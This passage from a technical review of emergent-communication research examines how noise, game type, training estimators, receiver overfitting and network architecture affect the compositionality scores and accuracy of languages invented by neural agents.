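P and X show why this could help. If the channel corrupts one symbol of a message in P, the receiver gets only one attribute wrong. In X, the red circle is 00 and the blue square is 10, so an error in the first symbol makes both attributes wrong. If each symbol has a 10% chance of being corrupted, the receiver gets 0.20 attributes wrong on average with P and 0.28 with X. Without noise, both codes work perfectly and the agents have no reason to prefer P.

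Kuciński and colleagues prove a general version of this result. If messages have one symbol per attribute and the alphabet has one symbol per value, the one-to-one codes that minimize the expected penalty are exactly the compositional ones. The proof requires that the penalty increase with each additional wrong attribute. If the agents earned a reward only when both attributes were right, P and X would do equally well, because each would succeed only when both symbols arrived intact.

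The experiments used images and trained networks, so they did not meet all the assumptions of the proof. The table shows averages over 100 seeds for each setting.

| Noise | Topsim, 5 symbols | Posdis, 5 symbols | Accuracy, 5 symbols | Topsim, 8 symbols | Accuracy, 8 symbols |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.79 | 0.57 | 97% | 0.79 | 98% |
| 0.06 | 0.84 | 0.62 | 93% | 0.74 | 98% |
| 0.10 | 0.87 | 0.69 | 89% | 0.80 | 98% |
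| 0.20 | 0.80 | 0.60 | 75% | 0.86 | 95% |
| 0.24 | 0.77 | 0.62 | 68% | 0.88 | 93% |
| 0.30 | 0.74 | 0.67 | 59% | 0.85 | 84% |

With five symbols, topsim peaked at a noise level of about 0.10. Its 95% confidence interval was 0.84 to 0.90 at that level and 0.76 to 0.82 without noise, so the rise is unlikely to be luck. On a scale where the chance level of 0.23 becomes 0 and a perfect score stays at 1, the two averages are about 0.83 and 0.73.

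The best noise level depends on the size of the alphabet. Researchers who tested only a noise level of 0.06 would conclude that noise helps with five symbols and hurts with eight. With four symbols, just enough to distinguish the 16 objects, accuracy was only 71% even without noise, and no noise level clearly raised topsim.

Accuracy probably fell because some pairs had learned codes that confuse objects even when every symbol arrives intact. If the test had included noise of 0.10, no receiver could have named both attributes correctly in more than about 82% of rounds with five symbols. The reported accuracy is 89%, so the researchers apparently tested the agents without noise.

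The averages combine these failures with some very regular languages. At a noise level of 0.16, topsim averaged 0.84 over all runs but 0.96 over the 47 runs with an accuracy above 90%. Reporting only successful runs would make the benefit from noise look much larger. Failures also affect the metrics differently. Between noise levels of 0.20 and 0.30, topsim with five symbols fell from 0.80 to 0.74 while posdis rose from 0.60 to 0.67. Leaving out an attribute does not lower a language's posdis, which reached 0.98 at an accuracy of 25% in the condition with shuffled tiles.

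Even noise levels are not directly comparable between studies. In the main experiment, the noise altered the probabilities from which the channel drew each symbol. When the noise instead scrambled symbols after the sender had chosen them, the useful noise levels were about ten times lower.

### Noise that favors redundancy

Longer messages give agents another way to cope with noise: sending the same information more than once. *Implicit Repair with Reinforcement Learning in Emergent Communication* (Vital, Sardinha and Melo, 2025) tested this in a referential game with photographs from ImageNet. Messages had ten symbols from a vocabulary of 20. In the noisy version, the channel had a fixed probability, often one half, of replacing each symbol with an "unknown" marker. The sender did not know which symbols were lost.

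The table shows accuracy with 4,096 candidates, averaged over ten seeds. In the noisy test, each symbol again had a 50% chance of being masked.

| Candidates in training | Trained without noise, clean test | Trained with noise, clean test | Trained without noise, noisy test | Trained with noise, noisy test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 39% | 27% | 1% | 14% |
| 64 | 79% | 67% | 5% | 33% |
| 256 | 94% | 91% | 6% | 54% |
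| 1,024 | 97% | 97% | 6% | 68% |

Each column uses a single test, so differences within a column can't come from test difficulty. Training with more candidates made the agents better at distinguishing photographs. With 1,024 candidates in training, adding noise during training did not reduce performance in the clean test and made a large difference in the noisy one.

Vital and colleagues conclude that the noisy channel made the messages redundant. Agents trained with noise could lose five of the ten symbols and still reach an accuracy of about 75%, roughly what agents trained without noise achieved after losing one. But the two groups differed in their receivers as well as their messages. Receivers trained without noise had never seen the "unknown" marker in training, which could explain some of their errors. Some messages from agents trained without noise may also have been redundant. Freezing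 both kinds of senders and training new receivers on masked messages would separate the effect of the messages from that of the receivers.

Redundancy can also make topsim undefined. Suppose a sender adds a third symbol to P, which is 0 if the first two are the same and 1 if they differ. The four messages become 000, 011, 101 and 110. If any one symbol is masked, the receiver can work it out from the other two. The first two symbols still give the color and the shape, but all the messages are now at distance 2 from each other, so topsim is undefined. Posdis falls from 1 to 0.67. If the sender instead repeated each symbol, both scores would stay at 1. Kuciński and colleagues acknowledge that, outside the assumptions of their proof, noise could favor error-correcting codes that are not compositional. Whether noise raises a compositionality score therefore depends partly on whether the messages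 have room for redundancy and what form it takes.

### What the sender sees and the receiver reports

The condition with shuffled tiles also tests how the input affects the language. Shuffling keeps most of an image's colors but breaks up its shapes. Without noise in the channel, both accuracy and topsim fell as the tiles got smaller.

| Images, 64 pixels wide | Accuracy | Topsim |
|---|---|---|
| Intact | 97% | 0.79 |
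| Shuffled tiles 32 pixels wide | 95% | 0.75 |
| Shuffled tiles 16 pixels wide | 79% | 0.67 |
| Shuffled tiles 8 pixels wide | 53% | 0.59 |

The researchers always used the same four colors and four shapes, so a different set of meanings can't explain the drop in topsim. Part of the drop may come from missing information rather than a less regular way of expressing what the agents knew, since many of them could no longer identify both attributes.

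In another condition, Kuciński and colleagues left the images unchanged but changed what the receiver had to report. They randomly rearranged the 16 combinations of color and shape into two artificial attributes, so one value of an attribute could cover, say, a red cube and a green sphere. Topsim measured against these artificial attributes was 0.59 without noise and 0.87 with noise of 0.12. The languages that followed the artificial attributes were not compositional in terms of color and shape.

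This result shows how much the compositionality of a language can depend on the task. The receiver's network had a separate output for each attribute, and the training penalized errors in each one, so the game already divided the objects in the way that the metric was later used to detect. If the agents only had to pick the right image, they would have had less reason to divide the objects as the researcher expected.

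### Picking an object or rebuilding it

In *Semantics and Spatiality of Emergent Communication*, Ben Zion, Carmeli and colleagues (2024) explain why referential and reconstruction games can lead to different languages. They ask whether the languages are semantically consistent, meaning that objects that share a message are more similar than objects chosen at random. This requires the average variance among inputs with the same message to be lower than the variance among all inputs.

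Suppose a sender in the eight-object world can use only two messages, and compare two possible codes. In the first, the message names the object's color. In the second, the sender uses A if the object has an even number of the properties "blue", "square" and "large", and B if the number is odd. Each message covers four objects in both codes. In a referential game with one distractor, drawn at random from all eight objects, a receiver that knows the code succeeds 75% of the time with either code.

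In a reconstruction game, the color code is better than the odd-even code. If each attribute is 0 or 1 and the error is the squared distance between the real object and the rebuilt one, the receiver does best by producing the average of all objects that share the message. The average error is then 0.5 with the color code and 0.75 with the odd-even code, which is also the error with no message.

Ben Zion and colleagues prove that this difference between referential and reconstruction games is general. In a referential game with random distractors and a receiver that can learn any rule, the best possible result depends only on how often the sender uses each message. Even an arbitrary assignment of objects to messages can be optimal, as long as all messages are equally common. In a reconstruction game based on distance, every optimal language is semantically consistent, provided the sender can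 produce at least one semantically consistent language.

They then trained agents on two sets of images. The images in one set, Shapes, vary in the object's shape, color and position, and those in the other show handwritten digits. The agents' messages had four symbols from an alphabet of ten. Both kinds of agents took the same test with 41 candidates. Agents from the reconstruction game chose the candidate closest to the image they had rebuilt.

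| Images and game | Different messages used | Accuracy | Topsim | Variance within messages, compared with random grouping |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shapes, reconstruction | 307 | 32% | 0.34 | 48% lower |
| Shapes, referential | 252 | 62% | 0.09 | 18% lower |
| Digits, reconstruction | 2,524 | 88% | 0.365 | 64% lower |
| Digits, referential | 402 | 79% | 0.360 | 31% lower |

The random grouping is a good chance baseline because it keeps the number of images per message the same and shuffles only which images share a message. A language with many messages has small groups, which tend to have low variance even if they are arbitrary. Comparing each language with its own shuffled version removes this advantage.

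On both sets of images, the reconstruction game grouped similar images together more strongly. Topsim was much higher with reconstruction for Shapes, but for digits the difference was only 0.005, far smaller than the variation between the three runs. The paper's claim that topsim strongly favors reconstruction therefore holds only for Shapes. Ben Zion and colleagues suggest that compositionality matters more for Shapes, where the objects have several attributes.

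In theory, the referential game rewards agents for using as many messages as possible, but agents in that game used fewer messages than agents in the reconstruction game, especially for digits. The proofs describe optimal agents, but real networks may reach worse solutions or learn some groupings more easily than others.

These results are consistent with *Inductive Bias and Language Expressivity in Emergent Communication*, which found greater expressivity in a reconstruction game with symbolic input. But "reconstruction game" refers to different tasks. In many papers, the receiver earns credit only for assigning a high probability to the exact object, so a nearly correct answer earns no more than a completely wrong one. Ben Zion and colleagues show that such a game rewards the amount of information in the messages, regardless of whether objects that share a message are similar. Their argument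 for reconstruction applies only when the penalty depends on how far off the answer is.

### Describing sets of objects

A sender that describes a single image can succeed by mentioning some accidental detail, such as a bright patch. In 2021, Mu and Goodman therefore proposed games in which the sender has to describe what a set of images has in common. In the stricter version, the receiver sees different examples of the same concept, so details of particular images don't help.

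Among the languages that Boldt and Mortensen analyzed with CSAR, those from the two games with sets had a higher topsim than the one from the game with single images. They also had fewer synonyms, which may account for part of the difference. The meanings also change from individual objects to general concepts, which can alter the chance level and the ceiling.

Sets also allow meanings that a list of attribute values can't express, such as "blue or square" and "not blue". Mu and Goodman developed approximate compositional reconstruction (ACRe), described by Bailey and colleagues, to measure how messages express such meanings. ACRe first trains a small language model for each basic concept to imitate the messages that senders use for it. Further models learn to combine these models' outputs as "and", "or" and "not" combine concepts. The score is how accurately the combined models predict the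 sender's real messages. Like tree reconstruction error, ACRe requires the researcher to supply the basic concepts and how each meaning is built from them.

### Batches, test splits and translation

In 2020, Denamganaï and Walker examined some less visible settings, using agents trained with Gumbel-softmax. Small batches, in which the agents play fewer rounds before each update of their networks, led to higher topsim with symbolic input, but the effect was less clear with images. Allowing longer messages helped, while enlarging the vocabulary did not, even though both increase the number of possible messages.

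They also changed how they divided the attribute combinations between training and testing. This had a significant effect on generalization accuracy with images but not with symbolic input. A different split changes both what the agents learn from and how hard the test is, so the effect could reflect a real change in how well the agents generalize, a change in the test's difficulty, or both. Training agents on different splits but testing them all on the same held-out combinations would keep the test's difficulty constant.

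The choice of candidates also affects how easily an emergent language translates into a human one. Levy and colleagues tested this in *Unsupervised Translation of Emergent Communication* (2025), using a translation method that needs no paired examples. Languages from games with more varied content were easier to translate, but translation was still possible when the candidates were all similar. Translation scores also need to be compared with a chance level, because a system that ignores the messages and produces typical descriptions will sometimes be right, and more often when the images are similar.

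## Effects of the learning algorithm and training choices

Agents with the same networks, game and channel can develop different languages if they are trained differently. Selecting a discrete symbol keeps the receiver's error from reaching the sender, so the most basic choice is how to train the sender despite this. Of the 34 studies Bailey and colleagues tabulate, 16 used the straight-through Gumbel-softmax estimator, 11 used REINFORCE and four used a hybrid. Two used several methods, and one had the sender pick the symbols it would itself understand best.

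### REINFORCE: learning from the reward

A REINFORCE update has four steps:

1. The sender calculates a probability for every symbol, draws one at random, and repeats this until the message is complete.
2. The receiver acts on the message, and the round produces a reward R.
3. The training procedure subtracts a baseline b, such as the average reward in the batch.
4. It moves the sender's weights θ in the direction (R − b) × ∇_θ log π_θ(m | x), where π_θ(m | x) is the probability that the sender writes message m for object x.

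A message becomes more likely if its reward was above the baseline and less likely if it was below. The update doesn't identify which symbol caused a failure, so if ABB fails, all three symbols become less likely for that object, even if only the last one misled the receiver.

This makes the learning signal noisy. Suppose a sender is equally likely to write A or B for red, and the receiver succeeds 80% of the time after A and 60% after B. With no baseline and a step size of 1, the average update to A's raw score, from which the network calculates A's probability, is 0.05. The updates from single rounds have a standard deviation of 0.42, so the noise in the average takes about 70 rounds to shrink to the size of the signal. A baseline of 0.7 leaves the average update unchanged but reduces the number of rounds needed to about 20.

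Noise early in training can determine which convention the agents adopt, so different random seeds can lead to different languages. Both agents also keep changing, so a message that worked earlier may later fail. Games with very many candidates may need further techniques to stabilize training.

Researchers often add an entropy bonus, λ times the entropy of the sender's choices, to keep the sender from settling too soon on whatever worked first. The sender then does best if its probability for each symbol is proportional to exp(reward/λ). If two symbols differ by 0.05 in average reward, the sender should use the better one 99% of the time with λ = 0.01, but only 62% of the time with λ = 0.1. If the symbols work equally well, the sender does best by using each half the time, however small the bonus. An entropy bonus can therefore preserve synonyms, which lower topsim when researchers sample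 the messages.

### Gumbel-softmax: learning from the receiver's error

The Gumbel-softmax estimator replaces the random draw with a calculation that has a smooth version:

s_k = exp((log p_k + ε_k)/τ) / Σ_j exp((log p_j + ε_j)/τ)

Here p_k is the sender's probability for symbol k, τ is the temperature, and ε_k = −log(−log u_k) is noise made from a random number u_k between 0 and 1. The result is a soft list of positive numbers, one for each symbol, that add up to 1.

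In the straight-through version, the receiver gets only the symbol with the largest number. Training then calculates the sender's update as if the receiver had read the soft list, so the error can be traced back through smooth steps. The sender learns how a shift toward each symbol would have affected the receiver's error, which is far more information than a single reward. But the update is biased because it is partly based on a message the receiver never read.

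The temperature controls how far the soft list is from a real message. If the probabilities are 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 and there is no noise, the list is 0.78, 0.20 and 0.02 at a temperature of 0.5, but 0.39, 0.34 and 0.27 at 5. High temperatures make the updates steady, but the updates are for blends of symbols that never occur in a real message. Low temperatures bring the list closer to a single symbol, but make the updates erratic, with many close to zero and a few very large.

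Temperature differs from the entropy bonus, although both seem to control randomness. In the straight-through version, temperature has no direct effect on which symbol the sender picks, because dividing all the scores by the same number does not change which is largest. It affects the language only through what the sender learns. Without the straight-through step, the receiver reads the soft list during training, and the agents can pass information in its proportions. This information is lost when the test uses discrete symbols, so accuracy can drop.

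### Comparisons between the two estimators

Bailey and colleagues do not find either Gumbel-softmax or REINFORCE clearly better for compositionality. Comparing average topsim across papers would not settle the question, because a difference could come from the inputs. Seven of the 16 Gumbel-softmax studies in Bailey and colleagues' table used only images, compared with two of the 11 REINFORCE studies.

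Direct comparisons are more useful. When Samiei and colleagues gave the same tests to agents trained with each method, REINFORCE did better with random distractors and Gumbel-softmax did better with similar ones. Hu and Dai (2024), in *Exploring the Evolution of Multi-Agent Emergent Languages through Neural Iterated Learning*, report high topsim and accuracy when each generation of agents learns from the one before, particularly with softmax for decisions and REINFORCE for training. Because this result is for a combination of settings, it does not isolate the effect of the estimator. *Communicating artificial neural networks develop efficient color-naming systems* (2021) took another approach and repeated a whole experiment with both methods. This can show whether a finding depends on the estimator, even if it does not show which estimator is better.

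A learning rate that suits one estimator may be poor for another, so keeping all other settings identical does not ensure a fair comparison. In *Searching for the Most Human-like Emergent Language*, Boldt and Mortensen (2025) varied ten settings of a referential game over more than a thousand training runs. They rated each language by how well it prepared a language model to learn human languages. The learning rate mattered most, and no single value was best, so they recommend tuning it for each final set-up. All their agents used Gumbel-softmax, chosen because it is faster and more stable. They tried temperatures from 0.1 to 10, narrowed the range to 0.5–4, and fixed the temperature at 2 for the last search.

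*On the Spontaneous Emergence of Discrete and Compositional Signals* (2020) uses agents that send continuous signals, which allow ordinary backpropagation through the whole system, as discrete symbols do not. Discrete signals can then develop without the researcher imposing them. But most compositionality scores require discrete symbols, so the researcher must first sort the signals into groups, and the score will depend on the grouping.

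### Receivers that overfit

The receiver's training also shapes the language. Rita, Pietquin and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent Communication*, prove that the loss in a reconstruction game has two parts:

loss = H(X | M) + average over messages of KL(ideal receiver ‖ actual receiver)

The information loss, H(X | M), is the uncertainty about the object X that remains once the message M is known. The co-adaptation loss measures how far the receiver's guesses are from those of an ideal receiver, which knows exactly how often the sender uses each message for each object. The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between the two sets of guesses is 0 when they match.

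Two sender-receiver pairs can have the same total loss even though one has a vague language and the other has a poor receiver. In the world of eight objects, a code that conveys only color leaves four possible objects for each message, so its information loss is 2 bits, and with an ideal receiver the total loss is also 2 bits. The attribute code has no information loss, but if its receiver gives the right object a probability of only 1/4, the total loss is again 2 bits.

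Rita and colleagues used a million possible objects, each with six attributes of ten values, and trained the agents on only 4,000 of them. Messages had up to ten symbols from a vocabulary of ten. To separate the information loss from the co-adaptation loss, they froze the agents and trained a new receiver to approximate the ideal one. The information loss soon fell to about zero on both training objects and new ones. The co-adaptation loss kept falling on training objects but rose on new ones, so the agents were overfitting to each other's behavior on the training objects.

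The researchers then changed how the receiver learned. In one condition, they replaced it with an untrained receiver after every update of the sender, and trained the replacement until its results on a validation set stopped improving. In another, they trained each replacement for a fixed number of steps. Fewer than 50 steps left it undertrained, and more than 250 made it overfit. They also tried methods that limit overfitting with less computation: dropout, which randomly switches off parts of the network during training; weight decay, which keeps the weights small; and removing layer normalization, a step that rescales the network's internal values. The table shows averages over six seeds.

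| Training of the receiver | Generalization accuracy | Topsim | Co-adaptation loss on new objects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 58% | 0.22 | 4.64 |
| Dropout | 64% | 0.24 | 4.86 |
| No layer normalization | 70% | 0.24 | 4.68 |
| Weight decay | 72% | 0.25 | 4.29 |
| Weight decay, no layer normalization | 87% | 0.30 | 2.12 |
| Reset, stopped by validation results | 95% | 0.39 | 1.10 |
| Reset, best fixed number of steps | 95% | 0.42 | 0.97 |

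In every condition, the researchers measured generalization accuracy with a newly trained receiver, so the original receiver's skill could not explain the gain. The sender's messages about new objects must have become easier to interpret. When the researchers instead added weight decay to the sender, accuracy rose only to 62% and topsim stayed at 0.22.

Weight decay alone raised accuracy by 14 points but topsim by only 0.03, about the size of the variation between seeds. A study that reported only topsim could easily have missed the improvement in accuracy. Topsim was computed from sampled messages, so part of its larger increases could come from senders becoming less random.

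The accuracy figures are averages over the six attributes, and chance accuracy for each attribute is 10%. If errors on the attributes were independent, 58% per attribute would mean that the receiver got all six right for about 4% of objects, and 95% would mean about 74%. Studies that count an object as correct only when every attribute is right would therefore report much lower scores for the same languages.

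With images, resetting the receiver improved accuracy but not topsim. In a referential game with 1,000 candidates and about 2,000 training photographs of faces, accuracy rose from 39% to 69%. Topsim fell from 0.32 to 0.30 when the researchers compared the images by their embeddings, and stayed at 0.15 when they compared them by labeled attributes.

### Learning by imitation

Some experiments also train new senders to imitate older ones. Cheng, Rita and Poibeau (2023), in *On the Correspondence between Compositionality and Imitation in Emergent Neural Communication*, tested whether the learning method affects which language a new sender picks up. They trained 30 pairs of agents on a reconstruction game, which produced languages with topsim between 0.26 and 0.43. They then trained a new sender to imitate two to five of these senders at once.

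When trained by supervised learning to predict the experts' symbols, the new sender learned a nearly even mixture of their languages. When trained with REINFORCE and rewarded for each matching symbol, it favored the languages of experts with higher topsim. This preference was stronger when the entropy bonus was smaller.

Suppose two experts write A for an object and a third writes B. Supervised learning trains the sender to write A with probability 2/3 and B with probability 1/3, because it penalizes the sender for giving a low probability to any symbol that an expert uses. REINFORCE without an entropy bonus trains the sender to always write A, which matches the most experts. If there are only two experts and they disagree, both symbols earn the same average reward, so the sender can end up using the language that is easier to learn. An entropy bonus moves the sender toward an even mixture.

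Compositional languages seem easier to learn. When a new sender imitated a single expert, the rank correlation between the expert's topsim and the training time needed was about −0.65 with either method. Cheng and colleagues therefore suggest that REINFORCE selects compositional languages because senders learn them faster.

Bailey and colleagues cite this result as a possible reason to prefer reinforcement learning over Gumbel-softmax. But the experiment compared two ways of copying existing languages and did not test Gumbel-softmax, so it does not show which estimator leads agents to invent a more compositional language.

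The 30 original pairs used a world and a channel of the same size as those in the experiments by Rita and colleagues, where standard training gave a topsim of 0.22 and resetting the receiver raised it to about 0.4. The topsim scores of the 30 pairs covered almost the same range without any special treatment of the receiver. The two studies used different types of network and slightly different numbers of training objects. Comparing a reset receiver from one study with an ordinary pair from the other could therefore make resetting look useless, although it had a clear effect within its own study.

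### Training agents on the score

Vithanage, Wijesinghe and colleagues (2023), in *Accelerating language emergence by functional pressures*, added topsim to the training objective. For each batch, they calculated topsim as a Pearson correlation r over all pairs of objects (8,128 pairs for a batch of 128) and added a penalty of 0.5 × (1 − r) to the loss. They used only the ordinary loss for the first 1 to 20 batches because results otherwise varied widely between seeds.

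They also tested a sparsity penalty, which weakens most of the links between attribute values and symbols but protects the strongest ones. The table shows accuracy on objects not used in training, averaged over several worlds and batch sizes.

| Learning rate | Ordinary loss | Weight decay | Topsim penalty | Sparsity penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 89.0% | 89.1% | 91.0% | 96.5% |
| 0.005 | 90.7% | 92.8% | 96.5% | 98.4% |
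| 0.01 | 88.3% | 94.7% | 97.0% | 98.3% |

The topsim penalty improved results over the ordinary loss by almost 9 points at the highest learning rate but by only 2 at the lowest, where results varied by about 6 points. Testing only one learning rate could therefore make the penalty seem to help a lot or hardly at all.

The penalty clearly changed the messages. Here are four of the ten examples that Vithanage and colleagues print for objects with four attributes:

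| Attribute values | Ordinary loss | Topsim penalty |
|---|---|---|
| 7, 6, 3, 2 | IFIIHJ | GHDDJJ |
| 0, 7, 3, 2 | FIFJFE | FDDDJJ |
| 7, 0, 8, 2 | GJDEAE | GFBBJJ |
| 7, 1, 0, 4 | HHGFIF | GEIIFF |

The researchers say it is not immediately clear how the messages represent the objects. But with the topsim penalty, all ten examples follow a simple code. The first symbol gives the first attribute, the second symbol gives the second, and a doubled symbol gives each of the others. For instance, a value of 3 for the third attribute is always written DD.

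Because the agents trained on topsim, a high topsim isn't independent evidence of a better language. The same is true of related scores such as posdis. The code above would get a posdis of 1, but the penalty compares messages position by position, so it favors the kind of structure that posdis measures. Accuracy on new objects is better evidence because the agents did not train on them.

Other studies add terms to the training objective that overlap with the metrics. Bailey and colleagues describe an experiment by Hazra and co-workers that rewarded senders for mutual information between symbols and concepts, and for influence on the receiver. Topsim and posdis both rose, but posdis is itself based on mutual information. *A Compressive-Expressive Communication Framework for Compositional Representations* rewards senders, while they imitate their predecessors, for making the messages in a batch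 as different as possible. A large number of distinct messages there is therefore weak evidence that the game itself favors a rich language.

Choosing settings by the score they produce has a similar effect, even if the score never enters the loss. Boldt and Mortensen ran 282 trials in their last main search and selected the three languages that best prepared a model for Danish. The high scores of these three languages on the full set of human languages show what the game can produce with good settings, and a typical run would score lower.

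### When to stop and which runs to count

Vithanage and colleagues recorded each run's highest test accuracy over up to 100 passes through the training data, which tends to overstate accuracy because the highest measurement is partly luck. If a network's true accuracy stayed at 80% and each of 100 measurements had an independent random error with a standard deviation of 2 points, the highest measurement would average about 85%. In practice, measurements of the same network are correlated, so the bias is usually smaller. Choosing the stopping point on a validation set and then testing once would remove it.

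For objects with four attributes of four values, Vithanage and colleagues report 77.6% with the topsim penalty, against 37.5% in earlier work by Chaabouni and colleagues. The earlier agents also used a different estimator and trained for 3,000 passes instead of 600. Vithanage and colleagues did not run their own agents without the penalty in this comparison, so the 40-point gap can't be attributed to the penalty.

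Stopping all runs at the same training accuracy makes them equally successful on familiar objects, but gives slow learners more training. Stopping after a fixed time gives all runs the same amount of training, but their success can differ, and some languages may still be changing. Boldt and Mortensen recommend training until success stops improving instead of stopping at an arbitrary threshold. But in experiments by Rita and colleagues, agents became worse at communicating about new objects while their training results still improved, so training should continue only until validation results stop improving. Stopping early is also not a reliable way to get compositional languages. Ren and colleagues proposed in 2020 to stop imitation early so that new agents learn mainly the compositional features, but Cheng and colleagues could not replicate their results.

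Leaving out failed runs can make one algorithm seem to produce more regular languages than another when the two are equal. Suppose each of two algorithms produces five languages with a topsim of 0.8 and five with a topsim of 0.2. All ten of the first algorithm's runs reach the required accuracy, so its average topsim is 0.5. Four of the second algorithm's runs, all with irregular languages, miss the required accuracy and are left out, so its average rises to 0.7.

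This kind of selection can also happen before the final experiment. Rita and colleagues tuned dropout and weight decay for the best generalization accuracy, but considered only settings with which at least 75% of runs succeeded. They give no score for one combination of methods on photographs of faces because those runs failed to converge. The published scores therefore describe training that mostly works. If a study reports the number of failed runs and gives scores with and without them, readers can see how much selection changes the results.

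## Effects of agent architecture, perception and population

Agents that play the same game over the same channel with the same learning algorithm can still get different scores, because their networks differ in how much they can memorize, which rules they learn easily and how much information about an object reaches the part that writes the message.

Even a small change inside the agents can matter. In *Automated Semantic Rules Detection (ASRD) for Emergent Communication Interpretation*, ten senders and ten receivers communicated about images of two shapes, such as a filled circle and a cross, in one of four spatial arrangements. Each agent's image-recognition network produced a grid of features, one list of numbers for each region of the image. The researchers passed this grid to the rest of the agent in three ways.

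| Features passed on | Accuracy | Topsim |
|---|---|---|
| Average over all regions | 24% | 0.13 |
| All regions side by side | 36% | 0.22 |
| All regions side by side, each number first linked to one neuron | 27% | 0.24 |

The images and the attributes used to compute topsim were the same in every version. Averaging discards each feature's location, and the senders with averaged features wrote messages that gave no information about how the shapes were arranged, so their low topsim reflects a real gap in the language. The other two versions show that accuracy and topsim can rank agents differently.

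### Network size

A larger network can memorize more, which might make a compositional language less likely. Resnick, Gupta and colleagues (2019) tested this idea in *Capacity, Bandwidth, and Compositionality in Emergent Language Learning*, and illustrate it with objects that have one of five colors and one of five shapes. A holistic code needs 25 memory entries, one for each object, and five binary symbols per message, while a compositional code needs only ten entries but six symbols, three for each attribute.

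They predicted that compositional languages would emerge only within a window of network sizes:

k × (size of the grammar) < number of parameters < k × l × |D|

Here l is the message length, |D| is the number of training objects and k is a whole number. A network below the window can't learn the grammar, and one above it can store a separate message for every training object. Because k is unknown, the formula doesn't give the window's limits in advance, so the researchers had to look for them.

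They used a reconstruction game in which objects had six attributes with ten possible values each, giving a million possible objects. Messages had 19 to 25 binary symbols, and the two networks together had between 72,000 and 1.5 million parameters. A million objects need at least 20 symbols, since 19 give only 524,288 messages. But a code with separate symbols for each attribute needs 24, because ten values take four binary symbols.

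The results confirmed the lower limits. No pair solved the task with 19 symbols, and none did with 20 either, which the researchers attribute to the difficulty of training. Larger networks managed with fewer symbols than smaller ones, which is possible only if attributes share symbols. With 24 symbols, the best seed at every size above the minimum reached perfect training accuracy and a residual entropy of 0, so every attribute had its own group of symbols. But small networks failed with some seeds at every message length, while networks with more than about 366,000 parameters almost always succeeded once messages had at least 22 symbols. Larger networks would therefore look better than smaller ones in an average over all seeds, but hardly any different if only the best seed were reported.

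The number of parameters is also only a rough measure of capacity. A second design, with its parameters distributed differently among the layers, had a similar minimum size but failed with 22 symbols.

Resnick and colleagues never found an upper limit on network size. Memorization was possible but rare. One run with 971,400 parameters scored 100% on training objects and 0% on validation objects, which contained a pair of attribute values that never occurred together in training. They conjecture that the networks may still have been too small to memorize the whole mapping, or that this type of network may favor compositional codes. The first explanation seems less likely, because they also found no upper limit with only four attributes (10,000 objects) and up to 1.7 million parameters. They also suggest that the large number of training examples nearly forced the networks to generalize. Weight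 decay, which they used in training, may also have kept them from finding the limit, since Rita, Pietquin and colleagues later found that it reduces overfitting.

Nobody knows whether the pattern holds for much larger networks. Bailey and colleagues report that most senders in the studies they surveyed have fewer than 5.6 million parameters, the size of an image-recognition model designed for mobile phones.

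### Recurrent networks, attention and Transformers

Almost all the surveyed studies with multi-symbol messages use recurrent networks, such as LSTMs and GRUs. These read or write one symbol at a time and update a running summary at each step. With attention, a network can draw on a whole set of inputs and weight them differently at each step. Transformers, the networks behind large language models, use attention throughout.

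The order in which a recurrent network processes symbols can shape the code. Bailey and colleagues describe a 2020 experiment by Devaraj and co-workers in which LSTM receivers reconstructed handwritten digits. For these receivers, early symbols carried more meaning and later ones added progressively finer detail. Posdis may underrate such a code, because an early symbol can narrow down several attributes at once.

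Ri, Ueda and Naradowsky (2023) compared agents with and without attention in *Emergent Communication with Attention*. Agents with attention could focus on different parts of a 7 × 7 grid of image features for each symbol. The other agents had the same number of parameters but received only the average of the grid. Each image showed two items of clothing from ten classes, such as a T-shirt and a sneaker. The sender and receiver saw different pictures of the same two classes, and messages had two symbols from a vocabulary of 20. The agents trained on 30 of the 45 possible pairs of classes and were tested for generalization on the other 15.

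Topsim and generalization accuracy were higher when both agents had attention, whether they were LSTMs or Transformers. Giving attention to only one of two LSTM agents did not raise topsim, so a study needs to report both agents' architectures. Attention also improved training accuracy, but some pairs without attention reached the same training accuracy as pairs with it, about 75%, and still generalized worse. Better learning of the task therefore doesn't fully explain the result.

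It is unclear how much of the gain comes from attention itself, because the agents without attention also had poorer input, with the features of the two items averaged into one list of numbers. In the experiment with pairs of shapes, keeping all the regions side by side raised topsim from 0.13 to 0.22 without attention. A third group of agents that received the whole grid but had no attention would separate the two explanations. Ri and colleagues also report only the ten best agents in each condition, chosen by generalization accuracy, so a typical run probably scored lower.

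They deliberately don't compare LSTMs with Transformers, because the two differ in several ways at once. Other evidence is contradictory. According to Bailey and colleagues, Perkins found in 2021 that recurrent networks learned an artificial compositional language more efficiently than Transformers, while Hupkes and co-workers found in 2020 that Transformers generalized better than LSTMs on compositional tasks. This evidence is also indirect, because the researchers supplied the data in both cases and the networks did not have to invent a language. There is no good basis yet for correcting a score for the type of sequence model.

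The attention experiment also shows how perception affects a language. One symbol stood for pullovers, coats and shirts, and another for sandals, sneakers and boots. The score counts a pullover and a coat as no more alike than a pullover and a boot, so a language does not score higher for grouping similar-looking clothes.

### Agents that communicate about noise

Bouchacourt and Baroni (2018), in *How agents see things*, ran the experiment mentioned earlier, in which agents trained on photographs also communicated about random noise. The sender chose one of 100 symbols to indicate which of two pictures was the target. Depending on the version of the game, the agents saw either the same two pictures or different pictures of the same two categories. In the noise test, random numbers replaced the image features.

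| Training game | Test: same pictures | Test: different pictures | Test: random numbers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same pictures | 100% | 72% | 95% |
| Different pictures | 98% | 83% | 87% |

Chance level is 50%. These figures come from the best seed for each game, and in the game with different pictures only 19 of 100 seeds trained successfully.

Bouchacourt and Baroni examined how the agents represented the pictures using representational similarity analysis (RSA), which works like topsim but compares two sets of representations instead of objects and messages. In the game with identical pictures, the two agents' representations in successful pairs had an RSA score of 0.98 with each other but only 0.33 with the input features. In the four pairs that failed, the agents' representations aligned less with each other (0.39) and stayed closer to the input (0.58 for the sender and 0.42 for the receiver).

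As the representations drifted, pictures of the same category became less similar to each other, so the drift was not a useful simplification that made all dogs look alike. Two avocados had a similarity of 0.82 in the input but −0.27 in the sender's representation, while a cabin and a telephone went from 0.02 to 0.94.

Success on noise does not by itself rule out that the agents communicate about meaningful features. Suppose one input number measures how doglike a picture is, and the sender uses A if the left picture has the higher value and B otherwise. This code is about dogs, but it works equally well on random numbers, because one of two random values is always higher. The drift away from the input is stronger evidence against meaningful features.

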